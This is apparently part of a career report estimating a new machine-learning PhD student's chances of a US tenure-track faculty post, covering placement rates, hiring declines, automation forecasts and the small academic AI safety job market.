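The estimated chances are lower for machine learning alone. *Outcomes of Advertised Computer Science Faculty Searches for 2022*, a survey by Wills, reports that AI, data mining and machine learning accounted for 26% of the tenure-track posts filled by the institutions surveyed. If the same is true of the top 25 departments, about 13 of their 50 posts for newcomers are in these areas. If half of Berkeley's 50 AI students want to be professors, Berkeley alone has 25 candidates for those 13 posts. Its usual share would be one or two posts, so about 6% of its candidates would succeed. The true rate is probably higher, because top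 departments may hire a larger share of their faculty in AI, and AI students can also compete for posts in areas such as data science and theory.

The odds also depend on class size. In 2014, the four programmes together awarded 161 doctorates, about 40 each. If Berkeley now graduates close to 100 people a year, its recent graduates face more competition from classmates than the multiplier reflects. A programme with the same reputation but a smaller class would offer better odds.

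### Estimates for three kinds of post

Counting all four-year colleges raises the average placement rate from 10% to about 17%, so about 7% of graduates hold posts at institutions that do not award PhDs. No survey shows how often graduates of the four leading programmes take such jobs. If their rate is between half the average and the full average, 26% to 29% of them get a tenure-track post of some kind. If 75% to 80% of them would accept any such post, 32% to 39% of those willing get one.

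| Tenure-track post within five years | All graduates of the four programmes | Those who want such a post | Plausible range for those who want one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any US four-year institution | 27% | 35% | 25% to 55% |
| US research university | 22% | 30% | 20% to 50% |
| Top-25 department | 9% | 13% | 6% to 20% |

Being willing to teach at a college adds only a few percentage points to the chance of becoming a professor, because these graduates already do well in hiring at research universities. Insisting on a top-25 department cuts the chance by more than half.

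Few graduates who start at a lower-ranked department move up later. Of the 88 moves that Wills confirmed, about 6%, or about five people in a year, were from a department ranked 51st to 100th to one in the top 50. Another 17% were between top-50 departments, so these departments hire experienced professors mainly from one another.

### Publications

The number of papers a candidate has published helps to predict where they will work, but not very precisely. Way and colleagues counted the papers that each new professor had published by the end of their first year in the job. They adjusted the count for what is normal in each subfield and expressed it in standard deviations from the average. The median score was −0.21 for men who moved to a more prestigious university than the one that trained them, and −0.32 for men who moved to a less prestigious one. The scores for women were almost the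 same. (The medians are negative because a few very prolific researchers pull up the average.)

A difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation is too small to predict much about any one person. The data also cover only people who became professors, and the difference between them and graduates who applied without success could be much larger.

Advice to doctoral students often emphasises first-author papers, because they show that the student led the work. Way and colleagues did not distinguish these from other papers, because the meaning of author order varies between subfields, and they did not weight papers by the quality of the journal or conference. There is therefore no good basis for estimating a computing student's chance of a professorship from their number of first-author papers.

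The evidence from biology is mixed. *An updated and expanded characterization of the biological sciences academic job market* covers applicants from three hiring seasons between 2019 and 2022. Men had more first-author papers in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*, the field's most prestigious journals, but women received more offers. Such papers may still help an applicant, since committees may have compared candidates on many other things.

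Way and colleagues estimated that a woman in computer science needed about one more paper than an otherwise similar man to get an equally prestigious post, a difference of roughly 10%. But adding gender to their model did not significantly improve its predictions, so the estimate is uncertain.

Collaboration may also matter. Across all the fields Hong and colleagues studied, students whose papers had more co-authors than was normal for their field were more likely to become professors. Each additional unit on their scale of co-authorship went with 11% higher odds. As with the other evidence on co-authors, differences in ability may explain part of the link.

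### Postdocs

New computer science professors have become more likely to have done a postdoc. In Way and colleagues' data, 15.5% of those who started before 2002 had done one, compared with 28.1% of those who started later. In the 2025 CRA survey, 38% of new assistant professors came directly from a postdoc.

The share of new faculty hired straight from a PhD, without a postdoc, varies between surveys. Among the 2022 hires in Wills's survey, 31% had just finished a doctorate and 23% came from a postdoc or similar research post. In the 2025 CRA data, only 17% were new PhDs. Part of the difference is probably because Wills, unlike CRA, included colleges without doctoral programmes, which may expect less research experience. The hiring years and the definitions of a new PhD also differ.

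Way and colleagues found that a postdoc helps mainly by giving people time to write more papers. Once their model included publications, adding postdoctoral experience did not significantly improve its predictions of where people would be hired. Adding postdoctoral experience and geography together improved them slightly. People with postdocs were somewhat more likely than those without to get a better post than the model predicted, so a postdoc may also help a little through new contacts or a well-known supervisor.

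A postdoc also allows a candidate to apply again. If someone has a 20% chance in each of two hiring seasons, and the results are independent, the chance of success in at least one is:

1 − 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.36

In practice the second attempt adds less than this, because a candidate whom every department rejected the first time is more likely than average to have a weak application. New papers or a better job market could improve the candidate's chances.

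Doing several postdocs is less promising. In the biology survey, applicants who had held more postdoc positions did not receive more offers. Some of them had probably taken another postdoc because an earlier job search failed, which would hide any benefit from the extra experience. Still, the result gives little reason to expect a third postdoc to help someone who has not found a faculty job after two.

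### Research area

A graduate's chances depend more on the number of vacancies per candidate than on the total number of vacancies. AI was the largest area of hiring in 2022, but it also produces very many candidates. Security looks better on this measure, with 15% of the posts filled and only 6% of new doctorates. If people trained in security filled those posts, a security graduate was about two and a half times as likely as the average computer science graduate to find a post in their own field.

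Departments wanted to hire even more security researchers than they did. Security accounted for 19% of the posts they were trying to fill, but some departments left posts empty or hired in other areas. AI accounted for a larger share of the posts they filled than of the posts they were trying to fill.

AI graduates also had an advantage in 2017. According to CRA's *Outcomes of Advertised Computer Science Faculty Searches for 2017*, AI, data mining and machine learning accounted for 8 percentage points more of the filled posts than of the new doctorates. The number of AI doctorates has grown a lot since then, so the advantage may have disappeared.

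*AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education*, an article on the jobs website Academic Jobs, gives more recent figures but is a weaker source. It puts AI, data mining and machine learning at 29% of the tenure-track computer science posts advertised for 2026. It also describes nearly half of the posts as AI-related, but that figure includes the 21% in security. AI graduates now have slightly worse odds than other computer scientists if they earn more than 29% of new computer science doctorates, and slightly better odds if they earn less than that.

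Competition can differ greatly between areas of the same department. *Miscellaneous*, part of an online guide for computer science job seekers, gives the example of Purdue in 2005, where the department had 380 applicants for three posts. Only 20 of them worked in programming languages, and the department interviewed six or seven of those for one post. The ratio of applicants to posts across a whole department can therefore mislead someone in a small speciality. For example, a machine-learning student whose work also counts as security could compete in a less crowded search as well as in the main AI one.

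### The adviser

Students of recently appointed professors are slightly more likely to become professors themselves. Hong and colleagues divided advisers by how long ago they had earned their own doctorates. The table adds up their yearly counts for mathematics and computing graduates from 2006 to 2015:

| Adviser's time since own doctorate | Graduates | Got a faculty post within five years | Rate |
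|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 years | 4,010 | 548 | 13.7% |
| 10 to 20 years | 5,362 | 706 | 13.2% |
| More than 20 years | 6,014 | 698 | 11.6% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is only 2 percentage points, and it varies from year to year. In the class of 2015, the rates were 16.6% for students of early-career advisers and 9.3% for students of late-career ones. In the class of 2014, students of late-career advisers had a slightly higher rate.

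Students who choose young advisers may differ from those who choose older ones, so Hong and colleagues compared students who had started in the same field at about the same time, at similarly ranked universities and with similar publication records. In mathematics and computing, students of early-career advisers had 15.9% higher odds than students of late-career advisers. The odds did not differ significantly between students of early-career and mid-career advisers. An increase of 15.9% in the odds would raise a 30% chance to about 33%.

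Even that difference was no longer significant once Hong and colleagues accounted for students' papers and citations during the doctorate. One explanation is that younger advisers, who need publications for their own tenure reviews, work more closely with their students and help them publish more. But ambitious students may prefer young advisers, and the matching cannot rule that out.

Older advisers may help students reach better universities. Among mathematics and computing graduates who became professors, the odds of working at a university ranked in the top 11% to 20% were 36% higher for students of mid-career advisers than for students of early-career advisers. This result is fragile, because the data are also consistent with an increase of less than 1%. It is also one of 30 comparisons, covering five fields, three tiers of university and two comparisons between advisers, and one or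 two of these would probably look significant by luck.

Late-career advisers do seem to pass on their contacts. In mathematics and computing, their former students had 24% higher odds of later working independently with the adviser's collaborators than students of early-career advisers did. Those contacts could help a new professor's research, but students of late-career advisers were no more likely to become professors.

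An adviser's career stage is therefore a poor reason to choose one adviser over another. These data don't measure other differences between advisers, such as how well they train researchers or how strongly they recommend their students.

### Applications and offers

The most detailed survey of applicants, *A survey-based analysis of the academic job market* (Fernandes et al., 2020), mainly covers the life sciences. Its 317 respondents applied for faculty posts in the 2018–19 season. They sent 7,644 applications and received 359 offers, or one for every 21 applications. The median applicant sent 15. About 42% of applicants received no offers, 33% received one, and about a quarter received two or more.

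In a single hiring season, 58% of these applicants received at least one offer, though those who did may have been more willing to answer the survey.

Applicants with offers had typically applied to more places than those without, and the later biology survey found the same pattern. Some unsuccessful candidates may have applied to too few departments. But additional applications help only if they go to departments hiring in the candidate's field, so 50 applications would not necessarily produce more than twice as many offers as 20.

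For computer science, the guide for job seekers quotes figures from the University of Michigan, which include a small number of teaching posts:

| Hiring season | Applications | Interviews | Offers | Applications per offer | Offers per interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 442 | 44 | 27 | 16 | 61% |
| 2023–24 | 591 | 38 | 15 | 39 | 39% |

In the second season, an application had about a 2.5% chance of producing an offer. Someone who sent 15 applications, each with an independent 2.5% chance, would have a 32% chance of at least one offer:

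1 − (1 − 0.025)^15 = 0.32

With the 6.1% rate from the first season, the chance of at least one offer would be 61%. A low success rate per application can therefore still give a reasonable chance overall. But the results are not independent, because departments look for similar qualities and often make offers to the same people. A typical applicant's chance is therefore lower than this calculation suggests, and a strong applicant's is higher.

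An invitation to interview is much better evidence of a person's prospects than anything known at the start of the doctorate. Michigan made offers to about four in ten of the people it interviewed in its tougher season. Respondents to Fernandes and colleagues' survey received 359 offers from 832 campus interviews, or 43%. A candidate with several interviews can expect much better odds than the group's 30%, though some of those offers may come from the few departments that everyone prefers.

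### Two published guesses

Two estimates written for people considering AI safety careers seem to conflict. One, by a person deciding whether to pursue academic research, gives those who want a permanent academic post a 15% to 30% chance of getting one. The other, by an academic who works in AI, gives a 30% to 75% chance of becoming an assistant professor at one of the top 100 American research universities within three years of graduating.

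The first estimate uses much the same method as this section. Its author collected placement rates from many fields and countries and thought it most likely that 10% to 20% of PhD graduates get a permanent post. Assuming that about 70% want one, the author divided the first figure by the second to get a 14% to 29% chance for those who do. The author acknowledged that the sources were probably not comparable. They included British and American data and fields such as physics and biomedicine, so the range is a rough guide to doctorates in general rather than to machine learning at a leading university.

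The academic's estimate of 30% to 75% applies only to someone who finishes the doctorate within six years and then applies for faculty jobs. They were thinking mostly of graduates of the top 50 or so computer science programmes, and knew that the person asking was interested in AI safety, wrote good English and was self-motivated. The academic based the range on personal experience rather than a count of graduates, and meant it to have an 80% chance of containing the right answer.

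An example shows how both could be right. Suppose that 40 of the 70 students who want to be professors actually apply, and that only applicants get posts:

| | Average programme | Leading programme |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 100 | 100 |
| Want a post at a research university | 70 | 70 |
| Apply for one | 40 | 40 |
| Get one | 10 | 22 |
| Success rate among those who want one | 14% | 31% |
| Success rate among those who apply | 25% | 55% |

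The figure of 40 applicants is invented, but it shows how much the choice of group matters. Success rates among those who want a post are close to 15% and 30%, the two ends of the first estimate. The rate for applicants from a leading programme is near the middle of the academic's range.

The 30% to 75% range assumes that the student finishes on time. The academic also guessed that someone who enrols in a good programme has a 70% to 95% chance of graduating within six years. Multiplying the midpoints of the two ranges gives about 43% for a new student who is certain to apply after graduating. Many students change their minds before then, so the figure for all new students is lower.

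The academic estimated a 5% to 50% chance of going directly from the doctorate to an assistant professorship at a top-100 university. Allowing three years raised the midpoint of the estimate from about 28% to about 53%, which fits the evidence that many new professors do a postdoc first.

For a first-year student at one of the four leading programmes who hopes to become a professor, 30% is the better starting estimate. The academic's higher range becomes relevant once the student has finished on time and decided to apply.

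## How the odds may change before a new student graduates

Someone who applies to doctoral programmes in December 2026 would start in autumn 2027 and, after five or six years, look for a faculty post beginning in 2032 or 2033. The odds will probably be worse by then than they were for recent graduates, because universities are advertising fewer posts and computing departments are losing some of the fee income that pays for those posts. However, fewer people are starting computing doctorates, which should eventually reduce competition. Automated research could also change the job before 2032.

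### Competitors already in training

Computer science departments are awarding more doctorates than ever while admitting fewer new doctoral students. In the 63 units that the Computing Research Association follows from year to year, doctorates rose 16.1% in 2025 to a record 1,351, but the number of students starting fell 15% to 1,446. The two figures describe people who entered at different times:

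| Started in autumn | New students | Finish after five or six years |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 1,230 | 2025 or 2026 |
| 2021 | 1,714 | 2026 or 2027 |
| 2024 | about 1,700 | 2029 or 2030 |
| 2025 | 1,446 | 2030 or 2031 |

(The figures for 2020 and 2024 come from working backwards from published percentage changes.)

The Computing Research Association (CRA) suggests that the number of doctorates may be at or near its peak. The class that entered in 2021, the largest, had barely begun to graduate by 2025. If 80% of its members finish, they will earn about 1,370 doctorates, slightly more than the record. The class that entered in 2024 is almost as large, so the number of graduates could stay close to its present level until about 2030 before falling by roughly 15%. CRA also expects the decline to come in the early 2030s.

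That timing will help a student who starts in 2027, but by less than 15%, because many new professors do a postdoc first. The candidates for a post in 2032 will therefore include people from the large classes that graduated in 2029 or 2030.

The number of new students fell even though more people applied. Between 2022 and 2025, applications to the same departments rose 88% from abroad and 44% from within the country. Across the whole survey, departments made about one offer for every eight applications. Some of the competition has therefore moved from the faculty job search to doctoral admissions.

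### Fewer advertised posts

Craig Wills, a computer scientist at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, has counted advertised tenure-track posts for ten hiring seasons. For the 2024 season, he collected advertisements that appeared between August and mid-November 2023. Where an advertisement listed "multiple" posts without giving a number, he counted four at a top-100 department and three elsewhere. The abstract of his report gives a total of 865 posts, but the tables add up to 879.

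Academic Jobs reports 588 posts for 2026, down 33% from 2024. Its article gives no source for these figures, but 588 is 33% below Wills's count of 879, so they probably come from a later count of his. The newest article on Wills's publication list is from October 2024, and the list has no count for the 2025 season, so it is unclear whether the drop took one year or two.

Machine-learning students have lost much less than other computer scientists. The table applies each area's share of the advertisements to the total number of posts:

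| Area | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, data mining and machine learning | 185 | 171 | −8% |
| Security | 158 | 123 | −22% |
| All other areas | 536 | 294 | −45% |
| Total | 879 | 588 | −33% |

AI and security now account for half of all advertised posts. *Fall Jobs Post 2025* (2025), a yearly article on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, advises job seekers to connect their research to AI, data science or cybersecurity. If many do, machine-learning graduates will face more competitors for those 171 posts.

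Advertised posts are not the same as hires, though the share that departments fill has been fairly stable. In Wills's surveys, institutions filled 241 of 323 posts (75%) in 2017, according to CRA, and 269 of 363 (74%) a year later, according to Wills, in *2018 Computer Science Tenure-Track Faculty Hiring Outcomes*. The 2025 figure for assistant professors was 78%. If institutions fill 78% of the 588 posts, and 34% of the people they hire come from other schools, the number of openings for newcomers is:

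588 × 0.78 × 0.66 = 303

That is equal to 14% of the 2,198 doctorates awarded in 2025. The same calculation for the 2024 season gave 20%.

Faculty openings at leading departments began to decline before the federal cuts of 2025. Top-100 departments sought 399 professors for the 2023 season and 328 for 2024, even though the number of these departments hiring reached a ten-year high. These totals depend heavily on how many positions are assumed when a department lists "multiple" openings.

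Hiring can also recover quickly. After the pandemic slump, the number of institutions advertising posts rose 70% in one year, to 400 for the 2022 season, according to Wills. A bad season in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about hiring in 2032.

### What departments expect

In 2025, departments expected to have 11.5% more assistant professors a year later, even though the number of tenure-track professors had fallen at every rank and 90% of departments had lost at least one faculty member.

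Earlier projections of this kind proved too high. Stanford HAI's charts show that departments planned to grow from 4,220 tenure-track professors in 2024–25 to 4,523 in 2025–26, an increase of 7%, but the units that report every year recorded a fall. The two groups of units differ, and CRA's new definitions of faculty roles may account for part of the fall, but the 11.5% still looks optimistic.

### Undergraduates and master's fees

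A department can usually make its best case for a new faculty post when it has more students than its professors can teach. Computational Complexity describes how a weak technology job market leads to fewer computer science majors, and therefore to fewer faculty posts.

Automation of coding tasks already appears to have slowed entry-level hiring, according to Stanford HAI, which also reports that the number of undergraduates majoring in computer science at four-year universities fell 11% between 2024 and 2025. The National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026) reports that enrolment in computer and information science programmes fell 8.1%, to about 606,000.

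Some of these students may have moved to related subjects. In the units that CRA follows every year, the number of new computer science undergraduates fell 12.9%. But when CRA compared a wider group of units over two years and included students of computer engineering and information, it found a rise of 1.2%. Stanford HAI sees signs that AI-related majors are becoming more popular. Universities would still need professors to teach those students, and machine-learning graduates would be well placed to apply.

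Faculty hiring follows student numbers with a delay. Computer science bachelor's degrees reached a record in 2025 because the large classes of the early 2020s were graduating, and Computational Complexity says some departments are still catching up on hiring. The current fall in enrolment may therefore affect hiring mainly later in the decade.

Two other trends suggest there will be fewer students around 2030. The American birth rate dropped around the 2008 financial crisis, so universities are beginning to see fewer 18-year-olds. *From Surge to Shift*, a report by the higher-education consultancy Encoura, says only 1% of high-school sophomores are interested in computer science, down from 4% two years earlier. Those sophomores will be undergraduates around when a new doctoral student starts looking for a post. Encoura calls the change a market correction rather than a collapse, and teenagers'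 preferences could change again.

The loss of master's students affects budgets sooner, because many of them pay full fees, and it can threaten faculty posts. Among 122 units, total master's enrolment in computing fell from 59,107 to 44,363 in one year, or by about 121 students per unit. At an illustrative $25,000 a year per student, the average unit and its university would have lost $3 million a year, enough to employ 12 professors at an illustrative $250,000 each in salary and benefits.

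This decline may not continue at the same rate. The number of new master's students dropped by 15%, while the total dropped by 25%, partly because unusually large classes from 2021 and 2022 had graduated. CRA also blames visa and immigration problems.

### Research money and hiring freezes

Federal grants pay for doctoral students, postdocs and equipment, and universities keep part of each grant for overheads. A new computer science professor typically needs several hundred thousand dollars in startup funding before winning any grants. A university therefore has a reason to postpone hiring when future grants are uncertain. The Computing Research Association's *Computing Research News* (2025) reported in April that uncertainty at federal funding agencies was affecting computing faculty hiring. By October, according to Computational Complexity, many universities had frozen hiring.

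The long-term damage depends on whether departments later fill the posts they froze. Suppose a department that usually hires three professors a year hires nobody for two years. If it hires nine in the third year, candidates have waited longer but lost no posts. If it hires only three, six posts have disappeared, and the people who would have filled them are competing with newer graduates.

Grant cuts also reduce the number of doctoral students a department can support. They therefore reduce faculty openings immediately and the number of graduates competing for jobs five or six years later. If funding recovered by 2032, someone who started a PhD in 2027 could benefit from the smaller cohorts without suffering much from the hiring freeze.

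Higher Ed Dive, a news site, reports that hiring of tenured faculty across all fields surged in 2025 despite financial pressure. This suggests that the decline in computing has causes of its own, such as falling enrolment. Over the longer term, though, the share of American faculty who are full-time tenured or tenure-track professors has fallen, from 53% in 1987 to 32% in 2023. Even if enrolment recovers, departments may hire lecturers rather than professors to teach the extra students.

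### Visa rules

Tighter visa rules reduce both the number of posts and the number of competitors, so their effect depends on a candidate's nationality. Computational Complexity cites a projected drop of 30% to 40% in new international students, whose fees support many universities. Losing that income would hurt every candidate. But the rules could also shrink future doctoral classes, because at least 64% of the students who started computer science doctorates in 2025 came from abroad.

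Another change is a $100,000 fee for employers who sponsor an H-1B, a visa for skilled foreign workers. If a new professor's startup package costs $400,000, the fee adds a quarter to that. For a postdoc on $80,000 a year, it would more than double the first-year cost. The fee could close off an important route to a professorship for foreign graduates, which would leave American citizens and permanent residents with less competition.

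According to Computational Complexity in October 2025, lawsuits or official reinterpretation might change these rules. If the fee applied only to people hired from outside the country, foreigners who had just finished American doctorates would avoid it and might gain an advantage over applicants abroad. Universities in other countries are also trying to recruit researchers from the United States, which improves the odds for anyone willing to leave.

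### What automated research could do to faculty jobs

AI already affects faculty hiring by making computer science look riskier to undergraduates. Automated research could affect it more directly, because it would change how many people a professor needs.

If AI systems wrote the code and ran the experiments, a professor could do the same research with fewer doctoral students. If each professor graduated 0.30 students a year instead of 0.45, the share who could become professors in a field of constant size would rise from 7% to 11%. Universities would still hire the same number of professors, but they would turn some people away at admission instead of after graduation.

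The effect on the number of posts is harder to predict. If AI made experiments cheap to run but could not judge which ones were worth running, people who could choose good questions and check the results would become more valuable. If AI could do those things too, funders would have less reason to pay for a professor's research group. Universities would still need teachers for as long as students wanted human ones, but they could hire lecturers for that.

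Any reduction would fall mostly on newcomers, because universities can rarely dismiss tenured professors. A university could shrink its computer science faculty by 3% a year just by not replacing the people who left, and new graduates would find almost no openings.

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do this work differ widely. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI improving AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

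The table compares these dates with the career of someone who starts a doctorate in autumn 2027 and becomes an assistant professor without doing a postdoc:

| Date | Stage of career | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2028 | Second year of the doctorate | AI matches the best AI researchers (Patel); 20% chance that it has surpassed all human experts (Erdil) |
| 2030 | Third or fourth year | AI matches the best experts in every field (Patel) |
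| 2032–2033 | Finishes and starts a faculty post | |
| 2038–2039 | Tenure review | |
| 2040 | One or two years after the review | Median date for full automation (Erdil) |

If Patel is right, then at least three years before the student finishes, AI will be able to do the research they are training for. Universities change slowly, so they might still be hiring professors in 2032, but past placement rates would be a poor guide to how many they hire.

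Erdil's median forecast puts full automation at about 2040, which would give the student time to finish the PhD, find a faculty post and probably get tenure. If the student first did a two-year postdoc, the tenure review would fall in 2040 or 2041, at about the same time as full automation. Either way, most of a 30-year career would come afterwards. Because the forecast is a median, it leaves an even chance that full automation comes later.

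The two forecasts also describe different events. AI could match the best researchers years before it replaces people in every job, so the gap between 2028 and 2040 overstates the disagreement.

### Three cases for the early 2030s

The cases below are judgements, and they assume that universities still hire people to do research. They start from estimates for recent graduates. About 10% of all computing graduates get a tenure-track post at an American research university within five years. Among graduates of the four leading programmes who want such a post, the figure is about 31%.

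Each case changes the growth in tenure-track posts and the number of doctorates per professor. Recent growth of 2.3% a year, together with departures, creates 5.6 openings a year for every 100 professors, who graduate 45 students. That is a ratio of 12.5%. In the middle case, there are 3.3 openings for 40.5 graduates, or 8.2%. The average graduate's chance falls in proportion:

0.10 × 0.082 / 0.125 = 0.066, or about 7%

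| Case | Yearly change in posts | Doctorates per professor | Average graduate | Leading programme, wants a post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent graduates | +2.3% | 0.45 | 10% | 31% |
| Best | +3% | 15% lower | 13% | 42% |
| Middle | None | 10% lower | 7% | 21% |
| Worst | −2% | Unchanged | 2% | 7% |

In the best case, AI degrees attract the students whom computer science has lost, federal money recovers, universities restore the faculty posts they froze, and doctoral classes stay at their smaller 2025 size. In the middle case, universities replace the professors who leave but add no new posts, because the enrolment boom that paid for recent growth has ended. In the worst case, fee income and grants keep falling, and graduates of the earlier, larger classes are still looking for faculty posts after one or two postdocs.

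The middle case seems the most likely, and the worst case more likely than the best. Student numbers and advertised posts have already fallen, while a recovery depends on changes in policy and students' preferences that have not happened yet. Machine-learning graduates should do somewhat better than the table indicates if AI keeps its share of the posts and candidates from other areas do not apply for them in large numbers.

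The possibility of full automation lowers all these figures. Someone who sees a 30% chance that AI will end ordinary faculty hiring before 2033 should multiply them by 0.7, which reduces the middle case from 21% to about 15%. Someone who shares Patel's expectations should give the table much less weight.

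## Academic posts in AI safety

Roughly 50 to 100 professors worldwide work mainly on AI safety. Universities in the United States and Canada probably appoint another 4 to 12 each year. Very few advertise these jobs as AI safety posts, so most candidates compete for posts in machine learning, security or public policy. AI safety attracted a lot of new funding in 2026, but much of it supports researchers who already have a post.

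### Counting the professors

The longer of two public lists of faculty in AI safety is the *AI Existential Safety Community*, run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that opposes developing AI that poses large-scale risks. It has 64 faculty members, 42 of them in the United States and Canada. Members can get funding for students and postdocs, but professors have to apply to join, so the list leaves out anyone who never applied. It also includes some people outside AI research, such as a lecturer at an observatory and a visiting law professor.

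The other list, 80,000 Hours' *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, sorts 58 people by research area. The largest named areas are truthful and honest AI (13 people) and interpretability (11), the study of what happens inside a model. The list is for prospective doctoral students, so someone can be on it without spending most of their time on safety.

Only 19 people appear on both lists, which leaves 103 different names. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate the size of an animal population. They mark the animals in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. The institute's list includes 19 of the 58 people on the 80,000 Hours list, or about a third. If it also includes a third of all the professors who could be on either list, the total is:

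64 × 58 / 19 = 195

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. Famous professors are probably more likely to be on both, which would make the estimate of 195 too low. But the lists have different purposes, which reduces the overlap and would make the estimate too high.

Many of these people do safety research alongside other work, and their link to the field can be loose. For example, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety centre at Berkeley, lists on its *Our People* page the computer scientist Emma Pierson, who also belongs to a Berkeley group working on precision health. Leaving out people who mainly do other work and adding those missing from both lists, such as Stephen Casper at Harvard, gives perhaps 50 to 100 people. That range is a judgement, since neither list records how people divide their time.

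The count depends heavily on the definition, and a broader one produces a much larger number. Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director of New York's AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that the state's new Center for AI Responsibility and Research will draw on more than 80 researchers with expertise in AI safety and security. The two lists together have only eight people in New York State, about a tenth as many. Some of the 80 may not be professors, though, and many probably work on security.

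Estimates of the whole field do not give a reliable count of academics either. The most cited one counts about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety in 2025 and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. Its author listed organisations and judged their size from staff pages, LinkedIn and published research. This method easily misses a professor working alone in an ordinary department. In the comments on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), an employee of one university centre objected that the centre's 25 staff cover a broad range of ethics and humanities topics, and another reader pointed to a large social science literature on AI governance. The estimate's author suspects that safety work has grown faster in academia than at new organisations, according to a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*.

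### Openings and candidates

The Future of Life Institute's list includes 24 assistant professors in the United States and Canada. If people hold that rank for about six years, universities appoint about four of them a year:

24 / 6 = 4

The list has only a third of the names on the other one, so the true number could be three times as high, or about 12 a year.

There seems to be no count of doctoral students who want to work on AI safety, but one can estimate it from their advisers. At the usual 0.45 doctorates per professor each year, the 42 faculty members would graduate about 19 students. Four openings for 19 graduates is 21%, compared with about 14% for computing as a whole. A young field has many recent hires, which would explain some of the difference. Some entries on the list are also out of date, and the figure of four is too high if any of the professors have been promoted since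 joining.

Many safety-minded students also have advisers who are on neither list. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues that the usual counts overlook academics. In a discussion of that essay, one critic said that most people doing safety research at universities have advisers with little useful to say about it. If there were as many of those students as the 19, the ratio would fall to about 10%, close to the placement rate for computing graduates in general.

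The number of potential candidates is growing quickly. One estimate from April 2026 was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete AI safety fellowships that year. These are short training programmes in which participants do research under a mentor. Most fellows are not about to apply for faculty jobs, but if even one in 20 eventually did, the 2026 fellows alone would supply at least 100 candidates.

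### What departments advertise for

Some universities advertise jobs in "AI safety", but several are temporary. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026) offered $124,200 to $156,000 for a one-year research job at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *Postdoctoral Research Opportunity on AI Safety*, which had a November 2025 deadline, was for a two-year postdoc in its college of information systems and public policy.

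The University of York's *Lecturer in AI Safety* post is an exception. A British lectureship is roughly equivalent to an assistant professorship. The person appointed works as a research fellow for three years and becomes a lecturer in 2028. But York uses "safety" in an engineering sense. The post is in a group that assesses the safety of complex computer systems, and candidates need publications that combine AI with safety analysis. A researcher who studies deception in language models but has never worked on safety analysis would probably not qualify, even though the safety of large language models is one of York's three priority areas.

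Despite its title, the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience* is a fixed-term post, not a tenure-track one. It is at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where an AI safety researcher could fit in well.

Tenure-track advertisements in the United States tend to use neighbouring terms:

- The University of Georgia's *Hiring tenure track assistant professor positions* covers one post in AI security and another in system security.
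- UC San Diego's *Assistant, Associate, or Full Professor (tenure track or tenured) in Artificial Intelligence* is a search in AI systems and security, open to all ranks.
- The University of Arizona's *Assistant Professor, Artificial Intelligence* asks for expertise either in AI for cybersecurity or in trustworthiness, explainability or fairness.
- The University of Colorado Boulder's *Tenure track faculty position at CU Boulder* is for "Trustworthy and Scalable AI Systems". It mentions safety, but mainly as something to establish with programming-language theory and formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software behaves correctly.

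A safety researcher can apply for many of these posts but has to compete as a security, systems or machine-learning researcher. That is easy for someone who studies attacks on AI models, and security has had more posts per graduate than most areas. It is harder for someone who mainly studies the long-term behaviour of systems that do not exist yet, because their work may not fit any advertised area.

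A Yale undergraduate reported that one of the professors most involved in hiring there specifically wanted AI safety people, but the student was not sure the professor really knew what AI safety was. Describing one's work as AI safety probably helps in a department that has already decided to hire in the field. Elsewhere, a strong record in an established area is likely to matter more. These are inferences from a handful of job advertisements, since nobody seems to have compared the success of safety candidates with that of other applicants.

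### Recent appointments

Casper's appointment is the best documented. SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025), a profile for a Singapore conference on AI, describes Casper in April 2025 as an advanced doctoral student at MIT and a research resident at the UK's AI safety institute. The Future of Life Institute supported the doctorate with a Vitalik Buterin Fellowship. Casper then took a job at Harvard Kennedy School, the university's public policy school, apparently without a conventional postdoc. The podcaster Liron Shapira describes the job as a new tenure-track post focused on AI safeguards and governance. According to the Kennedy School, Casper is also affiliated with Harvard's engineering school, and so keeps a formal link with technical research.

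David Krueger instead moved from one faculty post to another, which added a safety professor in Canada and removed one from Britain. Both lists still place Krueger at Cambridge, but *David Krueger*, from the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, gives the current job as assistant professor at the University of Montreal, working to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. CIFAR also awarded Krueger one of its AI chairs in 2025.

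In August 2026 the information school at the University of Texas at Austin appointed Chan Young Park as an assistant professor, according to the school's *Chan Young Park, Jiaxin Pei Add to iSchool's Human-Centered AI Expertise* (2026). Park studies how language models could better reflect the values and cultures of different users. The school calls this alignment, but someone who defines AI safety as preventing catastrophes might not count it as safety work.

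Two of these three people work outside computer science departments. A student who looked only at computer science vacancies would have missed both jobs.

Appointments like these make the path look easier than it is, because universities announce the people they hire but not the people they turn down. Three announcements would look the same whether 6 safety researchers had applied for faculty posts that year, a 50% success rate, or 60 had, a 5% success rate. Casper's route shows that a safety-focused doctorate can lead to a tenure-track post at Harvard, but it gives almost no evidence of how often this happens.

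### What the money pays for

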